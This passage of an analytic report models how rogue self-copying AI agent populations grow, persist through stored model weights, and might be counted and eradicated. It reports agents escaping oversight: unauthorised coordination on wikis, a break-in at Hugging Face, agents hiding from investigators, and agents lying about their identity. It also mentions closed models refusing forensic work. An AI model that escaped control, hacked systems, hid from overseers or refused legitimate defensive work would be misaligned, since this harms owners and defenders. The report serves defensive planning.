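Crawley and Tanaka call this a "toy theory" that is not meant to make precise predictions. It assumes that machines never become scarce and that a large population loses the same fraction of its agents as a small one, although a large one might attract more attention. It also assumes that agents can divide the work efficiently, and the results change considerably when Crawley and Tanaka relax that assumption. If a communication bottleneck limits how much useful work a group can do, the critical size in one version rises to about 550 agents, and if β is also below about 0.026, no population can grow. If the agents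 in large groups hinder one another, only populations of roughly 760 to 2,600 agents grow.

Data on β are also scarce. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of writing exploits for known software flaws. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the worked example, these values give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and the benchmark did not test whether agents could add more agents. A threshold plausibly exists for agents that cooperate well, but nobody knows where it is.

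### What the threshold means for defenders

If a population has a critical size below which it dies out on its own, defenders may not need to find every agent. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* describes the same hope in pest control, that a species could die out without further intervention once hunters push it below its threshold. The goats of Raoul Island, however, bred faster as their numbers fell.

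For rogue AI, the losses in the model include the defenders' own removals, so when the defenders stop, both μ and the critical size fall. Suppose that in the worked example μ/κ drops from 0.20 to 0.15 at the end of a campaign, because the only remaining losses come from owners who wipe their machines for other reasons. The critical size then drops from 463 to about 82, and a remnant of 200 agents that had been shrinking would start to grow. To stop safely, the defenders would have to get the population below 82, with some margin for chance.

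The same sensitivity makes extra effort by defenders more effective. If they raised μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.25, the critical size would rise to about 2,900. They could also cut communications between agents. In the example, 600 agents working together would grow in number, but two groups of 300 that could not communicate with each other would both shrink. More capable models would lower the critical size again.

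Agents that work alone have no critical size below which their population is bound to die out. If R would be above 1 without the defenders' efforts, even a single survivor could rebuild the population once those efforts ended, though the population might die out by chance first. Defenders would therefore have to remove every agent or keep suppressing the population indefinitely. Defenders who planned to rely on a critical size would need evidence that the agents depended on one another.

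Introductions can also raise a cooperating population above its threshold. Suppose the population in the worked example loses a fifth of its agents per interval. With four introductions per interval, a population that starts small settles at about 77 agents. With five, additions and introductions together exceed losses at every size, so the population keeps growing, and once it passes 463 agents it no longer needs introductions to grow. The simple endemic formula does not predict this because it assumes that R stays constant.

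### Growth when every part seems to be under control

The number of rogue agents can grow even when defenders measure R for each kind of agent, under each countermeasure, and always find it below 1. Cadotte constructs three mathematical examples of this. They show that such failures are possible, but Cadotte says that estimating how likely they are would require measurements of how real agents reproduce and interact.

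If agents that people run legitimately occasionally produce rogue ones, the rogue population can grow along with the authorised one, even when defenders hold R below 1. Suppose a company has 10,000 authorised agents, their number grows by 10% per generation, and each generation produces one rogue agent per thousand authorised ones. Defenders hold R among the rogue agents at 0.5. If the authorised population were constant, the rogue population would settle at 20. Because the authorised population is growing, the rogue population grows at the same 10% rate and reaches about 164 after 24 generations.

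Even if defenders caught every rogue agent before it copied itself, there would still be about 90 after 24 generations, and the number would still be growing by 10% each generation. To stop the growth, the company would have to reduce the fraction of agents that escape at least as fast as it added agents. This may be the most realistic of the three cases, since it requires only that the use of AI agents keeps expanding and that a small fraction of them escape.

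Two lineages of rogue agents can help each other. One might be good at stealing passwords and the other at finding computing power. In Cadotte's example, each lineage has an R of 0.75 on its own, so either would die out alone. When they are together, each one's R rises towards a maximum of 1.5 as the other becomes more abundant. If they start at equal size, both grow when each is larger than 0.5 units, where a unit can stand for any fixed number of agents.

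Cadotte also simulated this with individual agents, starting each lineage at 256 agents, which counted as one unit. After 12 generations, a lineage on its own had shrunk to about 8 agents on average. When both lineages were present and could help each other, each grew to about 5,000 agents in all 32 runs. When both were present but gained nothing from meeting, they shrank.

Here too there is a critical population size, but it depends on the mix of agents as well as the total. Lineages that started at 2 and 0.1 units nearly died out, while those that started at 1 and 0.25 units, a smaller total, dipped briefly and then grew rapidly. Defenders facing such a partnership might do best to concentrate on the scarcer lineage, since the common one cannot sustain itself without it.

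**Alternating countermeasures.** In a hypothetical case, rogue agents live on cloud servers and household devices. Under one countermeasure, agents on servers leave no successors, but each agent on a household device places two copies on servers before defenders remove it. Under the other, agents on household devices leave no successors, but each agent on a server places two copies on household devices before it is removed. If defenders keep using either one, the population is gone within two generations, because all the agents end up where they cannot reproduce. But if defenders switch countermeasures every generation, the copies can always land where they are able to reproduce. One agent on a household device becomes two on servers, then four on household devices, and after ten generations there are 1,024.

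This happens only if the timing is unlucky. Starting with the other countermeasure would have wiped out that first agent immediately, and the population also died out under all 20 random schedules that Cadotte tried. In a less extreme version, where each countermeasure lets a few agents reproduce on either side, 58 of the 256 possible eight-step schedules led to long-run growth when repeated. Cadotte proves that in this version the population always declines in the long run if defenders keep each countermeasure in place for at least two generations before switching. Two generations may take less than a day for agents that copy themselves within hours, and could take a couple of weeks for slow ones on household devices.

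## Stored model copies and new releases as sources of return

Even if defenders removed every running rogue agent, the model weights needed to start new ones would still exist as ordinary files. While nobody runs them, these files use no processor time, send no traffic and do nothing a security team could notice. Most of the introductions that keep a suppressed population from dying out (the I in the endemic-level formula) would start from such files.

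Their size is easy to work out:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of one of the largest open models in July 2026. The model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, in a 4-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits. The whole model fits on one portable hard drive. The model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

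Other people can shrink the files further, usually with some loss of quality. One compressed version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, would be about 875 gigabytes if it averaged the 2.5 bits per parameter in its name. A model with 9 billion parameters, like the one in Zhou and Freeman's hardware tests, needs 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Dormant copies left by rogue agents

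An agent that runs on its own copy of the weights has to put them on each machine that will run them. Stopping the agent doesn't delete the files, so an eradication campaign would leave copies wherever defenders had not wiped the disk. Other copies might remain in rented storage, or in the automatic backups of people who never knew their machine had run an agent.

Defenders can find exact copies of a known model by comparing digital fingerprints of files. But any change to a file changes its fingerprint, encryption hides the contents, and no scan can reach an unplugged drive.

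A stored model copy cannot start itself. A person or a running program, such as another agent or a small loader left behind for the purpose, has to load it. A leftover loader is ordinary malware, which security software already looks for. Disks also fail, and people replace old machines. Defenders could therefore probably make dormant copies rare and hard to restart, but they could not show that none remained.

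### Public downloads and their derivatives

If a developer has published a model, the copies that rogue agents leave behind are a small part of the problem. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 2.04 billion. Later figures from other sources are higher. Alibaba's models passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), and China's industry ministry puts total downloads of Chinese open models at over 10 billion (人民日报 [People's Daily], 2026, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态*).

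None of these figures is a count of stored copies. Lambert and Brand's data count every request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds a year. Downloads can also undercount copies, because a company can download a model once and install it on a thousand machines. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, most of which are probably too weak to sustain a rogue population today. The number of copies that matter is unknown, but much smaller than the headline figures.

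People also modify the models and publish the results. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models on its site. By August there were 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba counts more than 300,000. Each derivative has a different file fingerprint, and some have had their safeguards removed.

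Nobody could now close off this source of return. Hugging Face could take a model down, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people could still get copies that others had stored or posted elsewhere. A recall would also have to be very quick, because Hugging Face finds that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release. On the day Kimi K3 came out, Willison found seven companies already offering access to it through one marketplace.

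Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little a developer can do once a model's weights leak. That February the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. By March, volunteers had written software to run the smaller versions on ordinary computers, and Willison (2026) recalls trying two of them on a laptop. Meta released the next generation openly that July.

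### New releases, leaks and deliberate relaunches

Governments have more influence over unreleased models. They could require tests before a developer publishes weights, or forbid publication above some level of capability. Neither the United States nor China has gone that far. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, but would approve open-source technology automatically. An American order restricts DeepSeek's models in federal purchasing but does not affect copies elsewhere.

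Stricter rules would face organised opposition. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early, according to *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a general ban. But he said that the strongest models are hard to keep safe once their weights are public, and that all strong models should undergo safety testing.

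The letter's supporters have a good argument that a ban on open weights would take tools away from the people hunting rogue agents, even if it might slow the arrival of new ones. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, some closed models refused to help with the forensic work because of their safety restrictions. Its staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

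Even if publication is restricted, a closed model can leak through an intruder, an employee or an agent that copies itself out, and one leak to the public would have the same effect as a release. Better security at a few large developers could make leaks less likely, and improving it is more manageable than finding copies on millions of private disks.

Some people would restart agents on purpose, for profit, as sabotage or just to see what happened. They would supply things a stored file lacks, such as hardware, a harness and a first set of instructions. In April 2023 an anonymous user told an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to destroy humanity, named it ChaosGPT and posted its progress online. The agent ran some web searches and made a few social media posts. A similar prank with a model that can copy itself could turn out worse. Criminal penalties would deter some of these people and police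 could catch others, but laws have never eliminated computer crime.

### How often a stored copy would restart the population

A simple formula combines these possibilities:

expected restarts per year = S × a × e

S is the number of stored copies of models capable enough to sustain a population. Each copy has a chance a of becoming a running rogue agent in a given year, and each such agent has a chance e of establishing itself, meaning that its lineage grows instead of dying out. The expected number of introductions per year is S × a. For agents that work independently, the previous section's model of chance extinction gives e = 1 − 1/R when R is above 1, and zero otherwise.

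Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there are a million suitable copies, one in 100,000 of them becomes a rogue agent each year, and R is 1.25 when there are few agents.

| Change | S | a | e | Expected restarts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 2 |
| Owners delete half the copies | 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 1 |
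| Activation becomes ten times rarer | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Defenders cut R to 1.1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.9 |
| Defenders cut R below 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

With two expected restarts a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 86%. Defenders would have to remove 99.5% of the copies to reduce the rate to one per century by deletion alone.

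Even that calculation overstates the benefit of deletion, because it treats all copies as equally risky. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the million copies belong to people who each have a 1% chance per year of releasing an agent, and the rest belong to people who never would. There would still be ten introductions a year on average. If the government ordered everyone to delete the model and only the 999,000 harmless owners obeyed, that number would not change.

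Policy can therefore do little about S once a model is public, though it can do a great deal beforehand. Policing and control of hardware give it some influence over a. For a model as large as Kimi K3, cloud companies could check who rents suitable servers and what they run. Such checks would be much less useful against small models that run on a laptop.

The most promising factor is e, because anything that lowers R works against every new agent, whatever file it came from and whoever started it. If defenders hold R below 1, ten introductions a year still produce ten small clusters, but none of them lasts. Defenders would have to keep R below 1 for as long as the reservoir remained, which makes eradication very hard to achieve even if they eliminate every cluster.

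### The HIV reservoir

Doctors treating HIV have faced this situation since the 1990s. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying and can reduce it to undetectable levels in the blood. But HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, some of which are long-lived, resting immune cells. While such a cell rests, it makes little or no virus for the drugs to block or the immune system to recognise. The HIV researcher Robert Siliciano, quoted by MDedge, described the virus in this state as persisting "just as information".

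A typical patient has around a million of these cells, and no reliable outward marker distinguishes them from healthy ones, according to *HIV Persistence, Latency, and Cure Approaches*. Siliciano, Kajdas and Finzi (2003), in *Long-term follow-up studies confirm the stability of the latent reservoir for HIV-1*, found that the reservoir had a half-life of 44 months in people whose treatment was working. At that rate, getting from a million cells to one takes about 20 halvings, or roughly 73 years, so patients have to take the drugs for life.

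Later work found that even 73 years was optimistic. In *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023) studied 42 people who had been treated successfully for an average of 22 years. If the earlier decline had continued, cells that could still produce infectious virus would have fallen to about 0.02 per million resting cells. In the samples where the researchers could grow virus, the average was 0.62. The decline had stopped after about seven years of treatment, and the reservoir might then have begun to grow slowly.

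This happened because infected cells divide, and each division copies the viral genes along with the rest of the cell's DNA, even while the virus is inactive. Stored model weights can persist in a similar way. Backup software copies them, people move them to new computers, and websites host them again, all without anyone running an agent. A reservoir of popular model files may not shrink over time.

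In the same study, participants had 3,018 blood tests for the virus over their years of treatment, and only three showed more than 400 copies per millilitre. Suppression can therefore hold for decades against a reservoir that nobody can remove. McMyn and colleagues chose people whose treatment had worked, so the result doesn't show how often suppression succeeds.

Starting early can make a large difference. Vela, Carrere and colleagues (2024), in *Profound reduction of HIV-1 reservoir cells over 3 decades of antiretroviral therapy*, followed twins who caught HIV around birth and began treatment at ten weeks. Over 28 years, their intact viral genes became 4,000 to 13,000 times rarer. With a 44-month half-life, they would have become only about 200 times rarer. Two patients are weak evidence, and infants' immune systems differ from adults', but similar reasoning supports securing an escaped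 model before others copy it.

Resting HIV-infected cells reactivate by chance, probably every day in most patients, whereas a stored model file may never be used. HIV patients also have drugs that work on the virus whenever it reappears, but defenders against rogue AI would have to keep finding new measures if later agents were more capable or used different methods.

### The remaining smallpox stocks

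The people who eradicated smallpox also left a reservoir, but a very different one. In the 1970s dozens of laboratories held the virus. WHO persuaded nearly all of them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two authorised collections remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one at a Russian institute. The Russian collection is now at Vector, near Novosibirsk. WHO inspects both sites. In the formula, *S* is tiny, guards and biosafety rules keep *a* low, and vaccine stocks would help keep *e* low after an escape.

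Even this system has had gaps. In 2014 a worker clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in at least two of them could still grow. The virus's genetic sequence is also public. In 2017 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA bought from a company. Smallpox could probably be rebuilt too, but only by people with unusual skills and equipment.

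Smallpox has stayed eradicated for more than four decades, partly because so few people can get hold of the virus. The closest AI equivalent would be a closed model whose developer kept the weights secure. With a popular open model, millions of people could have copies at home, and many of them would be using the model for work.

### The dispute over irreversible release

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, because a release would be almost impossible to undo. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more powerful AI.

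The argument is that a government unable to eliminate every copy of a model would have to control the hardware that runs the copies. Copies are easy to make, and even ordinary training spreads the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train may run on only a few, so inspectors would have to watch every small cluster in the world, not just a small number of enormous training centres. Barnett recommends tracking AI chips now, while most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large datacentres.

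The main reply is that stored weights do nothing without suitable hardware and someone or something to run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that open releases are "one-directional" but note that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models and so has a commercial interest in the question.

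The reply is fairly strong for today's largest models. Anyone running a rogue agent on Kimi K3 needs a datacentre server or a provider willing to rent access, and the provider can close the account. The lack of evidence about loss of control is less reassuring, because nobody has observed a self-sustaining rogue population from either an open or a closed model. Tse and colleagues say they would add the risk if such evidence appeared, but by then developers could not withdraw models they had already released.

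The two positions differ mostly over how long hardware will remain an obstacle. Weights do not wear out, while processors get cheaper and software for running models gets more efficient. A model that needs a datacentre server in 2026 might run on an office workstation some years later. Whether it would still be dangerous depends on how much defences had improved by then.

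## Counting a hidden population and certifying that it is gone

To know whether a rogue population is shrinking or has fallen below its critical size, defenders need an estimate of how many agents are running. A list of the agents they have found is not enough, because the undetected ones matter most. Ecologists have methods for estimating uncounted fish, and epidemiologists for estimating unreported infections, but these methods work less well on a population that is trying to hide.

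### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second sample is an estimate of the share of the pond's fish caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, needs only two incomplete lists of the population.

Suppose Team A finds 200 rogue agents, Team B independently finds 150, and 30 agents are on both lists. Team A found 30 of Team B's 150 agents, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all agents, there are 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 of them. In general:

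estimated total = (Team A's list × Team B's list) / number on both lists

The teams have seen 320 different agents between them, so about 680 are still undiscovered. Because the overlap is only 30 agents, chance alone gives the estimated total of 1,000 a 95% range of about 700 to 1,250.

The larger problem is that some agents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, 200 conspicuous and 800 quiet. Team A finds 80% of the conspicuous agents and 5% of the quiet ones, for a total of 200. Team B finds 60% and 3.75%, for a total of 150. The lists are as long as before, but now about 97 agents are on both, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula gives about 310, less than a third of the true number.

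Deliberate hiding makes this worse, because an agent that avoids one kind of search will often avoid others too. If another 5,000 agents were invisible to both teams, the two lists and the estimate would stay the same. Statisticians can partly correct for uneven visibility when they have three or more lists, but no correction can account for agents that had no chance of appearing on any list.

The estimate can also be too high, for example if Team A searches cloud servers and Team B searches household devices, so that the overlap is small. The same happens if Team A wipes the agents it finds before Team B looks, or if the teams fail to recognise that they have found the same agent. That last mistake would be easy with identical copies that move between machines. If the teams missed half of their 30 matches, the estimate would double to 2,000.

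The trend in one team's finds is a reliable guide to the trend in the population only if the team always finds the same share of the agents. A team that finds 20% of 1,000 agents one month and 10% of 1,200 the next will report a fall from 200 to 120, although the population grew by a fifth.

### Why counts of botnets disagreed

Security researchers have spent two decades trying to count botnets, which are sets of compromised machines under shared remote control. Their estimates have often differed by a factor of ten or more. In 2007, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the lack of an agreed definition of size. A botnet's footprint is the number of machines it has infected over its life, and its live population is the number connected at a given time. Some botnets had footprints of more than 100,000 machines but far smaller live populations.

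For a rogue AI population, the live figure is closer to the N in the growth models. The footprint still matters for eradication because surveys of activity cannot detect dormant copies of the weights.

Even with an agreed definition, the estimate depends on what investigators count. When Rajab and colleagues counted the identifiers that bots used, the largest botnets seemed to have more than 450,000 members. Counting internet addresses gave about 100,000. Several machines in one office can share an address, which lowers the address count, while a bot that reconnects under a new identifier is counted again.

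The error ran in the opposite direction with Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and credit card details. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues took control of it for ten days (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009). The infected machines reported to the researchers' server and sent data that distinguished one infection from another. The researchers counted about 180,000 infections, but according to Help Net Security's *How to steal a botnet*, more than 1.2 million internet addresses contacted the server. Home internet providers often give a customer a new address, so the same machine can appear many times. Counting addresses would have overestimated the botnet's size nearly sevenfold.

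Investigators can also distort one another's counts. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that estimates of Flashback, a botnet of Apple computers, ranged from about half a million to a million machines on a single day in 2012. One security firm's count later fell to tens of thousands, while another firm still counted 700,000. The Russian company Dr.Web, which had discovered the botnet, blamed a server run by an unidentified third party. It said this server kept infected machines waiting for a reply, so they never contacted the servers other firms were using to count them.

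Torpig and Flashback were fairly easy to observe because their machines reported to servers that researchers could take over or imitate. Botnets without a central server are harder to observe. One common method is to request a list of contacts from each known machine, then request the same from those contacts. This can undercount by a factor of about 100, partly because most infected machines are behind home routers or firewalls. If rogue agents shared a message board, investigators could count them there, but they would have no such place to count agents that worked alone.

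### Traces of AI agents on public websites

In 2026 volunteers began looking for signs of uncontrolled AI agents on the public internet. The agents they traced mostly ran on computers that a company owned or rented, so they were not a self-sustaining rogue population. But the search is the closest thing so far to a field test of how well outsiders could count such a population.

On 4 September, collusion.wiki published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by researchers working with a group called the Nightingale Collective. They had found about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been sharing answers to a timed research task. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

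Nobody outside the company knows how many agents wrote those posts. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports more than 3,700 different names, or about five posts per name, but an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. Some agents impersonated the site's moderators. The wiki also did not keep very short edits, and a few deleted pages are unrecoverable.

A second investigation shows that estimating the number of agents from their traces can go badly wrong. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* studied what the agents in July's break-in had left on a link-shortening site. About 700 agents had created almost a million links, or about 1,400 each, from which the investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code. Someone who assumed five traces per agent, as the names on the wiki suggest, would have estimated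 nearly 200,000 agents.

Other volunteers soon joined the search, including Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher who gave the wiki data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group that organises on the chat service Discord. By 10 September the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though most of the finds were a handful of posts and many lacked independent confirmation. Two days later Satter and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, described the activity as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. Their count of ten sites drew on six independent investigators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue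 AI agents did more than first thought*.

Comparing several investigators' lists with capture-recapture would underestimate how many sites remain undiscovered if the investigators searched for fingerprints from the same published data, as it did with the conspicuous agents above. The investigators would tend to find the same sites, so their lists would overlap heavily. Agents that used ordinary names, or left no text at all, would be missing from every list.

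The traces also show that activity can go unnoticed for months. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined about 30,000 requests, potentially from agents, in the records of a public web-scanning service. The activity went back to at least 6 March 2026, with weaker evidence from November 2025. They published on 23 September, more than six months after the March activity. The records they used were incomplete because the service also allows private scans.

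Inactivity in one place was poor evidence that agents had stopped elsewhere. Agents had edited wikis on 26 of the 30 days before 22 June, when they suddenly stopped, probably because OpenAI intervened. They returned for only two days, at the start of July. But on 9 July agents that collusion.wiki considers a separate group began attacking Hugging Face, and Cable and colleagues found similar requests on the scanning service as late as 16 September.

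Publishing findings can change what investigators see next. In *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), members of Swarmchasers describe more than 2,600 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud platform to extract data from a Chinese map service. They call the agents "a large group" but do not give a number. They released a preliminary report while the agents were still active, and soon afterwards found a message that seemed to show the agents knew about the report.

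The investigators then added text to their report that only agents would notice, inviting them to send requests. Some agents sent requests and answered questions about their task. One named the type of environment it was running in but refused to give details, for security reasons. Some agents also called themselves Claude, probably wrongly. Interviews might therefore help identify agents that have no reason to hide, but they would be a poor way to count agents that do.

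### What would count as a visible case

Polio mostly spreads without symptoms, but doctors can estimate its extent from the few children it paralyses. Ten paralysed children suggest about 2,000 infections. Paralysis works for counting because it is hard to mistake, it occurs at a roughly known rate, and the virus cannot choose to hide it.

The best equivalent for rogue AI would probably be investigators finding a machine running an agent that no person or organisation is responsible for. Less certain signs would include unexplained use of processors or electricity, and a break-in in which someone installed a language model. But nobody knows how many agents would be running for each one found. Agents could also lower the share found by avoiding whatever had exposed earlier ones, so the number of cases might fall only because the survivors were more careful.

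The most developed set of warning signs was designed for a different purpose. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a goal that fitted training but is wrong in new situations
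- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

Their warning scale runs from level 0, when nobody has observed any of these, to level 5, when control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Level 2 covers sporadic incidents in real use, and level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

This could help governments notice that control is weakening, but it would be much less useful for certifying that a rogue population was gone. Level 0 means nobody has observed an indicator, which would also be true if the agents were well hidden. Several of the indicators describe how a model treats its operators, and a rogue agent has no operators. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is the most relevant indicator, since every rogue agent needs a machine to run on.

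Polio campaigns also test sewage, which can reveal the virus even when nobody falls ill. In 2013 Israeli health workers found wild poliovirus in sewage, and it kept circulating for months without paralysing anyone. A similar approach to rogue AI would be to inspect a random sample of machines, whether or not their owners suspected anything. Inspectors could find an agent on a sampled machine even if it behaved quietly, provided they could recognise it.

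Random inspection can show that agents are rare, but it is poor at showing that there are none. If inspectors examine n random devices and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the share of devices running an agent is below about 3/n. For a clean sample of a million devices, that limit is three per million, so as many as 60,000 agents could still be running on the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices. If the inspection recognised only half the agents it met, the limit would be 120,000. To lower the limit to 100 agents, inspectors would have to examine about 600 million devices, even with a perfect test.

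Even a test that wrongly flagged one clean device in a million would produce 20,000 false alarms if defenders ran it on every device. Investigators would have to resolve all of them before reporting a count of zero.

### What a silent period can prove

Suppose a campaign has stopped finding agents. How confident should defenders be that none are left? Their answer depends on what they believed beforehand and on how likely they were to notice a surviving population. If p is the initial probability that agents remain, d is the chance of detecting them in any one year, and n is the number of silent years, Bayes' rule gives

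probability that agents remain = p(1 − d)ⁿ / (p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p)

Suppose the initial probability that agents remain is 50%, and a surviving population has a 50% chance of being detected each year. It would go unnoticed for three years with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. After three years without a detection, the probability that agents remain is then 0.0625 / 0.5625, or about 11%.

| Chance of detection per year | Probability that agents remain after three silent years | Silent years needed to get below 1% |
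|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 44 |
| 25% | 30% | 16 |
| 50% | 11% | 7 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2 |

How much a lack of detections shows depends on the chance of detection, which nobody knows for rogue AI. Suppose defenders start with even odds that agents remain. If they knew the yearly chance of detection was 50%, three years without a detection would lower the probability that agents remain to 11%. If they think the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, the probability falls only to 33%, and nearly nine-tenths of that 33% comes from the 5% case. A long period without detections is therefore good evidence that no careless population remains, but only weak evidence that a well-hidden one is gone.

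The formula also assumes that nobody starts a new population. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone did, the probability could never fall below about 11%, however long passed without a detection.

In *Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (1996), Martin Eichner and Klaus Dietz simulated polio in a population of 200,000 to find how long the virus could circulate without paralysing anyone. They found that health workers would have to go more than three years without seeing a case to be 95% certain that it had died out. The wait is so long because few infections cause paralysis. If one in 200 does, there is still about a 5% chance that 600 infections in a row will cause none. For smallpox, which almost never spread without visible symptoms, WHO required only two years without a case and offered a $1,000 reward to anyone who reported a genuine one.

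The three-year figure is reliable only if surveillance is good. WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, after more than a year without a case of wild polio. In August 2016 health workers found new cases in the north-eastern state of Borno, parts of which the armed group Boko Haram controlled. Genetic tests showed that the virus descended from a strain last seen in 2011. It had been spreading undetected for about five years in places few health workers could reach. Rogue agents on private networks, or in countries that do not share information, could persist in much the same way.

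### When to stop searching

Since certainty is impossible, campaigns need a rule for stopping. Many stop when the chance that the species is still there falls below a threshold, such as 5% or 1%. Tracey Regan and colleagues argued in *Optimal Eradication: When to Stop Looking for an Invasive Plant* (2006) that searchers should stop when another survey would cost more than the damage it could be expected to prevent. They applied this rule to bitterweed, which Australian officials had tried to eradicate in Queensland, and found that the officials had searched for longer than the rule required.

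A simplified version for rogue AI would be to search for another year as long as

P × d × D > c

P is the current probability that agents remain, d is again the yearly chance of detection, D is the damage if defenders stop too early, and c is the cost of searching for a year. Starting from a 50% chance that agents remain, the rule gives these results:

| Damage from stopping too early, in multiples of a year's search cost | Silent years before stopping if d is 50% | Silent years before stopping if d is 5% |
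|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 76 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 211 |

A thousandfold increase in the possible damage adds only ten years to the search if detection is good, but if detection is poor, the search is either not worth starting or lasts for generations. Defenders would therefore gain more from improving their detection methods early than from planning to search for longer. The rule no longer works if a surviving population could cause unlimited damage, because then no probability of survival would be low enough to justify stopping.

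Searching for too long wastes a fairly predictable sum each year, and may also let governments keep unneeded powers to inspect private computers. But stopping too soon can undo the whole campaign. If one agent survived and its population doubled every five days, there would be about 1,000 agents after 50 days and a million after 100. By then, the people who could have stopped them might have moved to other jobs.

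Officials may still be tempted to declare eradication too early, since they get the credit at once and a resurgence may come after they have left office. Search teams have an incentive to delay the declaration, because their budgets depend on the threat. The smallpox campaign dealt with this by having separate commissions of outside experts examine the evidence before WHO declared the disease eradicated.

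Defenders also don't have to stop everything at once. After a few years without a detection, they could end the most expensive or intrusive searches but keep inspecting a small random sample of machines and requiring companies to report suspicious finds. That would be a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the Dahlem definitions would count it as elimination rather than eradication.

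## Conficker and the slow decline of abandoned worms

Since 2009, computer security teams have lived with the remains of Conficker, a worm they disarmed but never removed. It is probably the closest precedent for a rogue AI population held at a low level, and people who think such a remnant would be manageable can reasonably cite it. It is also unusually well measured, because the infected machines kept connecting to servers that defenders ran.

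### The outbreak and the response

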